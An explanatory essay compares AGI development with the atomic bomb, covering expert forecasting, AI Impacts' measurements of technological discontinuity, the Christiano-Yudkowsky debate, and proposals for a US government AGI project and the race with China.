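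Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in interviews. When the NZ Herald objected that superintelligence sounds fantastical, he replied that people had once said the same of nuclear fission. Human Journey's short piece on the book quotes his conclusion: "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake."

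Russell argues for precaution. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book, he criticises a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, which stated that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He also answers the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, Russell writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. His own forecast was cautious, and Dihal (2020) reports in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* that he loosely expected superintelligence within his children's lifetime.

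### How much a dismissal is worth

A small calculation shows how much weight a dismissal deserves. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being near, and that experts dismiss it 50 per cent of the time if it is near and 90 per cent of the time if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives:

chance it is near after a dismissal = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.05 / 0.86, or about 6 per cent

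These experts dismiss half of the technologies that are about to arrive, but their dismissal still lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to 6. If they dismissed near and distant technologies equally often, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. A dismissal could raise it only if experts dismissed near technologies more often than distant ones. Rutherford would be such an expert on Jenkin's account, in which he dismissed atomic energy because he saw the danger coming. AI sceptics in general have no obvious reason to do the same.

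With the same numbers, out of 1,000 such technologies, experts wrongly dismiss 50 of the 100 that are near and correctly dismiss 810 of the 900 that are not. The history looks so damning because writers collect the 50 mistakes. Rutherford had himself been wrongly dismissed. In 1907 Lord Kelvin, the most eminent physicist in Britain, rejected the evidence that atoms could change from one element into another, and said that he had read Rutherford's book on the subject and remained unconvinced.

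Correct dismissals make less interesting stories than mistaken ones. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists rejected the claim within months, and nobody has made a working power source from it since. Anyone who applied Clarke's rule to cold fusion would have concluded that the physicists were probably wrong. Taken literally, the rule implies that almost everything is possible whether a scientist says so or denies it, which would make his opinion useless as evidence.

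In this example, the estimate moves much further when experts don't dismiss a technology, rising from 10 per cent to about 36. Something like that happened in early 1939, when physicists had uranium fission to measure and their views of the chain reaction changed within weeks. Before then, nobody knew of an element suitable for a chain reaction, and being open-minded in 1933 would not have told anyone when to expect one.

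AI has no single measurement that could settle the argument so quickly. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, contrasts physicists' pen-and-paper estimates of a bomb's size with the poor tools for predicting what future AI systems will do. Expert opinion on AGI may therefore change more slowly than it did on fission, and the changes are harder to interpret. Company leaders who now say that AGI is a few years away also sell AI, and might say so whether or not it was true.

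AI experts' own forecasts are better evidence of their reliability than Rutherford's. Todd's comparison found that they had recently underestimated progress, which is a reason to give their dismissals even less weight. But the practical advice from Yudkowsky and Russell hardly depends on how much weight those dismissals get. If safety research takes a decade or more, even a 6 per cent chance that AGI is near is a reason to start, which was Rabi's point to Fermi.

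### Feasibility as a secret

During the war, doubt about whether a bomb was possible discouraged governments from trying to build one. Ord counts the feasibility of atomic weapons among the most important secrets of the period, although it was "just a single bit of information". Governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost, and they were afraid of paying for nothing. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything.

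Suppose a government thought a bomb would cost $2 billion if one was possible, but saw only a 10 per cent chance that it was. The expected cost per bomb would be $20 billion. Proof that a bomb was possible would cut that to $2 billion without any improvement in the technology. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov told Stalin that the main argument against uranium was that a solution would be too good to be true. The Soviet Union expanded its programme that year, and again immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built.

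Szilard had tried to protect the secret from the start. In March 1939 he and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Joliot-Curie's team refused, partly because the plan seemed to come from two refugees with no leading American scientist behind it. Once the team published its neutron count in April, nobody could contain the news.

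AGI has no exact equivalent of this secret. The human brain already shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and Russell asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform the brain. The cost and the time needed remain uncertain, as they were for governments in 1940. Companies reveal much of that information. OpenAI published its scaling laws, and whenever a company sells access to a new model, its rivals can try it and learn that its abilities are achievable. Investors also have less reason to fear paying for nothing, because a model that falls short of AGI can still earn money, whereas an unfinished bomb was useless.

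A company could still keep the kind of secret Ord describes by building a far stronger model and using it only internally. Outsiders might guess from indirect signs, as Soviet scientists did in 1940 when they worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb because well-known physicists' names began to disappear from the journals. But rivals may gain more from stolen methods than from knowing that something can be done. Barak singles out technical details, such as how implosion worked, among the secrets that helped the Soviet Union.

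## The bomb as a sudden jump: what studies of discontinuity measured

A technology that arrives early does not necessarily arrive suddenly, or vice versa. The first atomic bomb came two years later than the MAUD Committee had forecast, but it still exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. A technology can also arrive years ahead of every forecast through a quick series of small improvements. Anyone who cites the bomb as a precedent for a sudden AGI needs evidence about the size of the jump, which the short interval between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test does not provide.

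### How to measure a jump in years

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has tried to measure how sudden the bomb and many other technologies were. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers take the historical record of some measure, work out its average rate of progress, and calculate how many years of progress at that rate would equal a new invention's improvement on the previous record. They then subtract the years that had passed since that record.

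In their example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, an invention that only makes up for a century of stagnation in one step scores zero.

Many measures grow by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. For these the calculation uses logarithms:

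discontinuity in years = ln(new value / expected value) / g

Here g is the past yearly growth of the logarithm, and the expected value is what the old trend would have reached by the date of the invention. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the past rate, large if it equals at least a hundred, and robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-established trend.

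For the bomb, the most striking results come from the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of another explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* relies on three values. Gunpowder, from about the year 800, scores roughly 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful chemical explosive before the bomb, scores about 1.8 and dates from 1942. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, scores about 4,500. The calculation is then:

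g = ln(1.8 / 0.5) / 1,142 years = 0.00112 a year

expected value in 1945 = 1.806

discontinuity = ln(4,500 / 1.806) / 0.00112 = about 6,970 years

AI Impacts rounds this to 7,000 years. Over 1,142 years, explosives had doubled in power about once every 618 years. Fat Man added more than 11 doublings at once, which would have taken about that long at that rate. Grace (2015) had earlier estimated the jump at about 6,000 years by the same reasoning.

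The exact number is unreliable because the old trend is a line through two points more than a thousand years apart. Raising gunpowder's score from 0.5 to 0.55 adds over 500 years. Treating past progress as a fixed amount per year, instead of a percentage, gives about 4 million years. AI Impacts also tried leaving gunpowder out and still got more than 3,000 years. The jump is enormous on any reasonable choice, but its size in years depends as much on how slowly explosives had improved before 1945 as on the bomb itself.

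The score of 4,500 also understates the power of nuclear energy, because it counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the chemical scores count only the explosive. Later designers wasted much less of the weight. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best weapons of 1960 at 5 million times as powerful as TNT. That is another ten doublings in 15 years, so a very steep trend followed the jump.

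### The same bomb measured by cost

Military planners also care about the cost of an explosion, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in that cost. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of an explosion equal to one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
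| Early atomic bombs, average including the whole project | $111,000 |
| US weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The average comes from dividing about $20 billion by the combined yield of the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests, at 20,000 tons each. It would have fallen with every further bomb, because the factories were already built and the cost of making one more bomb doesn't include them.

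These are weak data, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked Charles Sweeney, the pilot about to bomb Nagasaki, what the bomb had cost, and Sweeney answered about $25 million. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the casing, fuse and assembly, so finished conventional bombs cost more than the table suggests. AI Impacts also treats the chemical prices as 1920 prices, but the hearing it quotes was about a spending bill for 1918. American prices rose a great deal in between, so TNT probably cost more than $10,500 in 2014 dollars, which would bring it closer to the figure for the bomb.

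AI Impacts could not calculate a discontinuity because it lacked a long record of explosives prices. It concluded only that the first bombs may have been no improvement in explosive power per dollar. The $400 figure for modern weapons is also rough, since some of them may be refurbished old ones, but it suggests that nuclear explosives became far cheaper over decades.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared the cost of killing people with atomic bombs and by firebombing. He used figures of about $10,000 per death for firebombing cities, though he was unsure of the conversion from pounds, and about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. Killing as many people as two atomic bombs would therefore have cost about $2 billion by firebombing, close to the cost of the Manhattan Project. He thought atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper than firebombing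 by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 of them.

Critics object that cost per ton leaves out what made the bomb important. One commenter on Christiano's post compared it to measuring an AGI's power in operations per second. A single bomber with an atomic bomb could cripple a city, while the great conventional raids of the war were whole campaigns. The commenter proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target. Other critics say that choosing the measure after the event can make a jump disappear. They also say that a physicist in 1939 would have learned more about the coming weapon by looking up the energy of fission than by studying the history of explosives.

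The critics are right that cost per ton leaves out delivery. Even if every aircraft carried ten tons, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take 2,000 flights, and the table omits their cost. But AI Impacts had a theoretical reason for choosing cost. If progress is usually smooth because people keep pursuing whatever gives the best return, it should be smoothest in cost-effectiveness, and there is no special reason to expect the same of explosive power per kilogram. The bomb is consistent with that theory, though the data are too poor to test it well.

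### Why the first bomb was so powerful

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are often thinking of the moment when a pile of uranium reaches critical mass and the chain reaction takes off. Yudkowsky has used this as a model for AI, in which an AI that becomes capable enough to improve itself sets off a chain of further improvements.

Grace argues that this sudden change inside one pile has little to do with the sudden change in weapons, since chemical explosives also work by chain reactions. In 1945 the source of the energy changed from chemical to nuclear reactions, and nothing in nature falls between the two. She sees no obvious equivalent of this gap in AI. She also notes that nobody knew concentrated uranium mattered until 1938. Even if weapons had improved smoothly from then until 1945, they would have gained around a thousand years of progress every year.

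The energy figures that Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, collected a few weeks later show how wide the gap is.

| Material | Energy per kilogram, in megajoules |
|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 3 |
| TNT | 4.6 |
| Hydrogen, the most energetic chemical fuel listed | 142 |
| Tritium, by radioactive decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium, by fission | 80,620,000 |

The weakest nuclear source in her list holds about 4,000 times as much energy as the strongest chemical one, but a better energy source does not guarantee a sudden jump. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet cars to break the land speed record did so by only a little, and the records then climbed steeply. The first nuclear weapons could likewise have been weak.

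Grace explains why they weren't by returning to the critical mass. Below it nothing explodes, so designers could not start with a very weak bomb and work up. This partly qualifies her January argument, which gave the threshold almost no role. A commenter replied that weak nuclear bombs are quite possible. The Americans later built one, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made with impure plutonium fizzles, blowing itself apart before most of the material has split.

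The objection is sound for the size of the explosion but matters much less for explosive power per kilogram. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. If Fat Man had fizzled, with the force of 500 tons of TNT instead of 20,000, its relative effectiveness factor would have been about 110, which is still a jump of more than 3,600 years. The energy gap therefore explains most of the jump, and the threshold may explain some of the rest.

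Grace was less sure why such heavy spending coincided with the jump. She suggested that a government that cannot buy a small nuclear capability may buy a huge one, just as people would buy toothpaste in large buckets if it were sold no other way. War also made the Americans willing to pay for speed. She called her guesses speculative, and thought it was at least partly a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

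For AI, her argument depends on whether any intermediate systems are possible between today's AI and AGI. AI companies have sold a long series of intermediate systems since 2020, which is evidence so far against a gap like the one between chemical and nuclear explosives. This record can't rule out an undiscovered better method, just as studying chemical explosives in 1930 couldn't have ruled out fission.

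### How rare such jumps are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 trends across about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events, including the atomic bomb, accounted for all 14.

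About a third of the trends contained a large and robust jump. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump in general, because it began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and investigated the promising ones. Even these trends each averaged only about one large, robust jump per thousand years of their history.

A jump's length in years also doesn't show how much it mattered. The Eiffel Tower scores nearly 10,000 years, more than the atomic bomb, although it was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder. The height record had barely risen since the Middle Ages, so almost any large new tower would have scored thousands of years.

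The kind of measure also seems to matter. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each one tracks what people want from the technology.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of ten years or more | With a jump of a hundred years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as the intensity of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
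| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Single features jumped often, but measures closer to a product's whole purpose rarely did. The bomb fits this pattern, because explosive power per kilogram, which jumped, seems to be a feature, while cost per ton of TNT equivalent, which did not, is closer to a measure of value. However, the pattern rests on few cases, which the researchers chose while looking for jumps.

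The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had no interest in jumps. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, equal to 24 per cent of the technologies. He then guessed that a thorough investigation would find about a third of those 12 to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, or 4 of the 50 technologies, roughly 10 per cent.

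To turn this into a yearly chance, Sempere counted how long each technology had existed before its first big jump, starting no earlier than 1750 and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, or about 1 per cent a year for a technology that jumps at all. For AI he raised the chance of a large, robust jump to about 30 per cent, and the yearly rate, assuming such a jump happens, to 2 per cent. He admitted he had no principled method for this adjustment.

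Someone who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation compared the two lists and found eight areas on both. AI Impacts had found a large and robust jump in three of them, which would suggest a rate nearer 40 per cent. But many of those areas were broad, and a field like robotics contains many technologies, most of which never jump. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to be conclusive. His method also depends on his own quick reading of encyclopaedia articles, so his 10 per cent estimate is best taken as a sign that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

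AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view about AGI. It rates the default chance of any particular large jump as quite low. It also reviews the arguments that AGI differs from other technologies in this respect and finds them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about

Christiano generally expects AI to improve without large jumps, and Yudkowsky expects at least one. Christiano accepts the bomb as an exception to gradual progress, and calls the arguments for a nuclear discontinuity "really strong, much stronger than any other technology". Physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between two of them. Victory in war depends heavily on energy per kilogram, whereas the electricity business does not, and nuclear power stations caused no comparable upheaval. Engineers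 also could not easily make a bomb cheaper by giving up some of its strength. He concludes that a general belief in gradual progress does not imply a strong prediction about the bomb, so the bomb is little evidence against that belief.

Christiano wrote that the United States took about four years to build the bomb, and that the bomb took another four to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin. He thought a four-year lead was enough for one country to dominate the others, but that a two-year lead probably was not. Several commenters doubted this. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and six weeks, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. It had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948, and slow aircraft to carry them. Another commenter thought a four-year lead in tanks or fighter aircraft would also have decided the war,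 which would make the bomb less exceptional than Christiano supposed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the wider question at length in 2021. Christiano argued that valuable technologies nearly always take a great deal of work, and that many people are already doing that work wherever the rewards are large. In his view, somebody therefore builds a poor version first, and the version that changes the world comes after years of investment. Yudkowsky accepted that much of technology develops this way. But he thought a small group could sometimes find a decisive method with no profitable predecessors, and that research teams rarely gain much from growing beyond about fifty people.

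Yudkowsky also endorsed an argument about a sensible person in 1800 who is told only that new physics will one day produce a bomb able to destroy cities. That person could not estimate the bomb's power from the history of boats, buildings or gunpowder, because that power depends on the physics. Yudkowsky and his allies think that what the first AGI can do likewise depends on how general intelligence works, and that the record of other inventions hardly matters.

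Christiano's side replied by asking what in AGI's case corresponds to the new physics. The history of ordinary technology is still a reasonable guide if AGI is today's kind of AI made larger and better, but it may mislead if general intelligence needs something different in kind. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe the disagreement in much the same way, asking whether the main gains in early AGI will come from existing systems improving along their own curves or from new systems on much steeper ones.

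Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means a finished system performing much better than the one before it. In her view, abrupt progress during a single system's training matters only if it leads to such a jump between systems. An AI could improve abruptly in training and still end up only slightly better than its predecessor, and a new system could be far better than the last even if it improved gradually during training.

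### Which measure would show a jump in AI

The two AI trends in AI Impacts' collection are old, and neither contains a jump of even ten years' progress. One compares AlexNet's error rate with results from the previous two years of the same image-recognition contest, and the other tracks the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Each measures a single skill. A test of AGI needs a measure of general ability, and any such measure is a proxy because nobody can observe the moment when a system becomes AGI.

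One candidate is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents, given real freelance projects that clients had paid for, produce work at least as good as a human professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

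A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months is very fast, at about four doublings. Whether it contains a jump depends on the trend just before the last step. If 21 per cent was the record until the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the previous three doublings had taken about a year, so the last one was worth about four months of progress. If the trend is treated as a straight line instead, the last step was worth a little over a year. The jump was smaller if other models had reached 21 per cent earlier or had already beaten it. Both estimates are far below ten years, though the record is so short that they are only a rough guide.

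The index may also exaggerate how suddenly the underlying ability changes. A project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so an agent that gets nine steps out of ten right may score nothing. If agents improve steadily, many projects can become acceptable at around the same time. The score also leaves out what the agent costs to run, so the cost of each accepted project would be a closer equivalent of dollars per ton of TNT.

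A more basic problem with applying AI Impacts' method to AI is that AI's trends are so steep. Before 1945, explosives improved so slowly that one just 12 per cent more powerful than expected would have counted as a hundred-year jump. For a measure that doubles every six months, even a ten-year jump means beating the trend by a factor of about a million.

A commenter on Sempere's estimate imagined that the United States had secretly run a Manhattan Project for AI for five years, at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That is ten thousand times as much, but training computation was then growing so fast that the increase equalled slightly less than four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

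METR's recent estimate for Anthropic suggests the same. A year of progress at twice the historical rate puts AI one year ahead of its old trend. At three times the historical rate, the top of METR's range, AI would take five years to get ten years ahead, and because that lead would build gradually, it would still not be a jump.

A forecaster could be right that AI will have no discontinuity and still be badly wrong about how quickly the world will change. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that take over AI research and speed up their own improvement, and its analysis does not depend on a discontinuous jump in capabilities. One of Sempere's critics proposed judging a technology by whether its effects come too fast for other people and governments to respond. The bomb easily meets that test, since Japan's government had three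 days between Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union needed four years to test its own bomb. The corresponding figures for AI would be how long rivals take to match a leading company's best system and how long a government takes to act once it knows what that system can do.

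## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and what governments did

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He made the forecast in "The Project", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to respond to AGI very late and then all at once, as it had to Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress start a government AGI project.

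### What Aschenbrenner and the commission proposed

In Aschenbrenner's account, the leading AI companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. The government might deal with the companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without having to own them. He expected AI to be improving itself rapidly by 2028 or 2029 and to be superintelligent, or much smarter than people, by 2030.

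He described his main claim as a prediction, but he also argued that a state project was the only sane choice. He thought start-ups could not keep out Chinese spies, and that anyone who stole a finished model would have a complete copy of the technology. He did not want a chief executive to have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and he doubted that competing companies would slow down together if a new system looked unsafe.

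Aschenbrenner did not want to copy every part of the wartime project. Even the vice president had not known about the bomb, but Aschenbrenner wanted Congress involved in an AGI project and suggested that the Senate confirm its key officials. After the most dangerous period, companies would develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used technology from its bombers to build the 707 airliner.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different targets, since a system could match most people at everything and still fall short of the best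 of them.

The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the money. They also asked that the secretary of defense give the things AI developers need a "DX rating", which is a claim to priority in supply.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that this rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold, for computing time in American data centres and for industrial transformers. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought the power came close to control over any resource the programme needed, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

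All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole. They set no budget or deadline for the AGI programme and named nobody to run it. Ball found no justification for the programme in the report's nearly 800 pages.

### The argument behind the proposals

Both proposals rest on much the same reasoning, which has four premises:

1. AGI will give decisive power to the country that has it first.
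2. AGI is close enough to sprint for.
3. A concentrated public effort would bring it sooner.
4. Without such an effort, a rival will get there first.

The case for a sprint depends on all four assumptions. If AGI is not decisive, coming second would do little harm. If it is thirty years away, no government can keep up a wartime pace until it arrives. If public money would not speed up the work, the programme would spend a lot of money only to change who is in charge. If no rival is close, there is time to go more carefully.

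Allied leaders held versions of all four beliefs when they committed to building the atomic bomb. They thought that the bomb would be decisive, that it was only a few years away, that a large effort would produce it sooner, and that Germany might otherwise build one first. The first three beliefs were broadly right, but the fear of a German bomb turned out to be wrong.

For AGI, the second premise is about timing, and the bomb's history is little help in judging it. The third depends on whether funding can produce the missing science and whether a government could get competing companies to work together. The first and fourth, which concern power and rivalry, turn an argument for funding AI research into an argument for a race.

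### Would AGI give one country decisive power?

Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do research would produce decades of military progress in a few years. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. His examples of new threats include superhuman hacking, engineered diseases, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them. He writes that a lead of months might then decide a war.

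A lead is decisive only if it gives the leader time to turn it into power that rivals cannot undo. The four-year American monopoly on the bomb was too short for that. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace, longer than the American monopoly lasted. But a country has to build new weapons as well as design them, and faster research does not make factories and shipyards ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner also expects robots to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. His case for a short, decisive lead depends heavily on that expectation, which is much harder to support than the claim that AI can speed up research.

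Ball doubts that a bomb is the right comparison. He points out that no modern army could fight without electricity or computers, but nobody thinks of its most fearsome weapons as fundamentally electrical. Those technologies run the factories, supply lines and communications behind the weapons. A Manhattan Project for electricity would have made little sense, and AGI might be the same kind of technology. Ball adds that many of the military uses the commission describes, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably don't need large general-purpose models.

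His comparison fits how the American military uses AI today. It is buying AI much as it buys computers, from several suppliers at once. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

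The comparison with electricity fits AGI less well. A system that surpassed the best human minds at every task could design a better weapon and plan how to use it, which electricity cannot do. So the first premise is fairly strong for the higher of the commission's two targets and much weaker for the lower one. Ball also expected the next generation of large models to disappoint people, but the rapid progress since 2024 counts against that prediction.

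Even if AGI would be decisive, a country gains no advantage from building it first if a rival can steal it. Aschenbrenner agrees, and he expects China to steal both the methods and the finished models unless the companies' security improves enormously. He thinks this risk alone is nearly enough to require a state project. But it is an argument for protecting AI companies, and a government could do much of that without racing to build AGI. Soviet spies also infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its military security and state control.

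### Would a rival get there first?

The fourth premise combines two claims, that China is trying to build AGI and that it would succeed before American companies that had no state project behind them.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. In the interview, carried in XM's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, his practical suggestion was to speed up permits for data centres, because a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models.

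The journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the commission's report for evidence that China is racing to build AGI and found none. The 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it. It does describe China's wish to lead the world in AI, but Lovely argued that this is a different aim. In a 2017 plan, the Chinese government set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which looks like ordinary industrial growth. The commission's summary lists AI with batteries, aviation and robotics among the industries that China subsidises.

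Lovely also found basic mistakes. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the field well had checked the draft, though they prove nothing about China. Ball, who found the same gap in the evidence, suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation as a test of the public's reaction. He based this partly on the odd phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds", which he quoted from the report. The executive summary has "surpass", so the wording is weaker evidence than the absence of any supporting analysis.

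None of this shows Helberg was wrong, and Lovely did not say he was. A public plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. The commission held six hearings with 59 expert witnesses and received classified briefings, and it may have put some of what it learned in a classified annex. But the public report did not give readers enough evidence to judge its most expensive recommendation.

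The argument depends just as much on the claim that China would win without an American state project, but this claim gets less attention. In 1942 no private company was going to build an atomic bomb, so the choice was between a government project and no bomb. In 2024 several American companies were already spending billions of dollars on AI with the stated aim of building AGI. A state project would therefore have to be enough faster than those companies to change who came first. Aschenbrenner again points to theft. He thinks leaving superintelligence to private companies would amount to handing it to the Chinese Communist Party, so China could win without overtaking them.

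Ball raises the opposite worry, that the United States might lose a race between governments. He quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build an enormous data centre in about six months, for example next to the Three Gorges Dam, and fill it with chips that were at the time scattered among many buyers. China had not yet made that effort, but an American programme that turned the contest into one of state mobilisation, which China is good at, might persuade it to start.

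### The race with Germany

Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues that the wartime race was largely an illusion, because Germany gave up on a full bomb programme in 1942. The dates support him, since the Americans spent nearly all their money from September 1942 onwards, after Germany had given up.

The Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb, because Germany had started early and was briefly ahead on reactors. Even an estimated 10 per cent chance of Hitler getting one could have justified the cost. So Belfield's history is a weak criticism of the decision to start, given what the Americans knew then.

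The later history is more troubling, because fear of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after Germany turned out to be no threat. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, since he had joined only to forestall Hitler, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Trinity test followed in July, and in August the Americans used their bombs on Japan, which had no prospect of building one soon.

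It also helped create a real race, because Hiroshima prompted the Soviet Union to speed up its work. Lovely worries that something similar could happen with China, and compares the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that it had four, while the United States had dozens, but by then the warnings had helped justify a large military build-up.

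To avoid both mistakes, an American government would need good intelligence about Chinese AI work and would have to decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down. The commission recommends neither for its AGI programme. Intelligence would also be harder to interpret than in 1944, because a large data centre training a model intended to be AGI looks the same from outside as one running chatbots for customers.

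### Would a race make the United States safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that faster American development could aid stability, for example by creating a lead so large that no rival thinks it worth contesting. By contrast, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has warned that treating AI as a contest with one winner encourages developers to cut corners on safety and security.

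The early nuclear years offer some support for each position. The American monopoly spurred the Soviet Union on, which counts against the hope that a large lead ends a race. The two countries never fought each other directly, during the monopoly or after it, but nobody can tell from a single case how much the bomb contributed to that.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a rival that could not catch up might attack the project instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They say advocates of an AGI Manhattan Project assume China would do nothing while the United States acquired permanent superiority. They expect sabotage, which could begin with spying on the project and secretly spoiling training runs, escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies,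 and in the last resort include bombing the data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The Allied attacks on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water in the Second World War are a precedent for sabotaging a rival's project. Oak Ridge and Hanford were safer because Germany could not reach them and hardly knew they existed. An American AGI project would have neither advantage. China would notice if Congress openly funded it and gave it first claim on the country's AI chips, and attackers can reach a data centre through its software from anywhere in the world.

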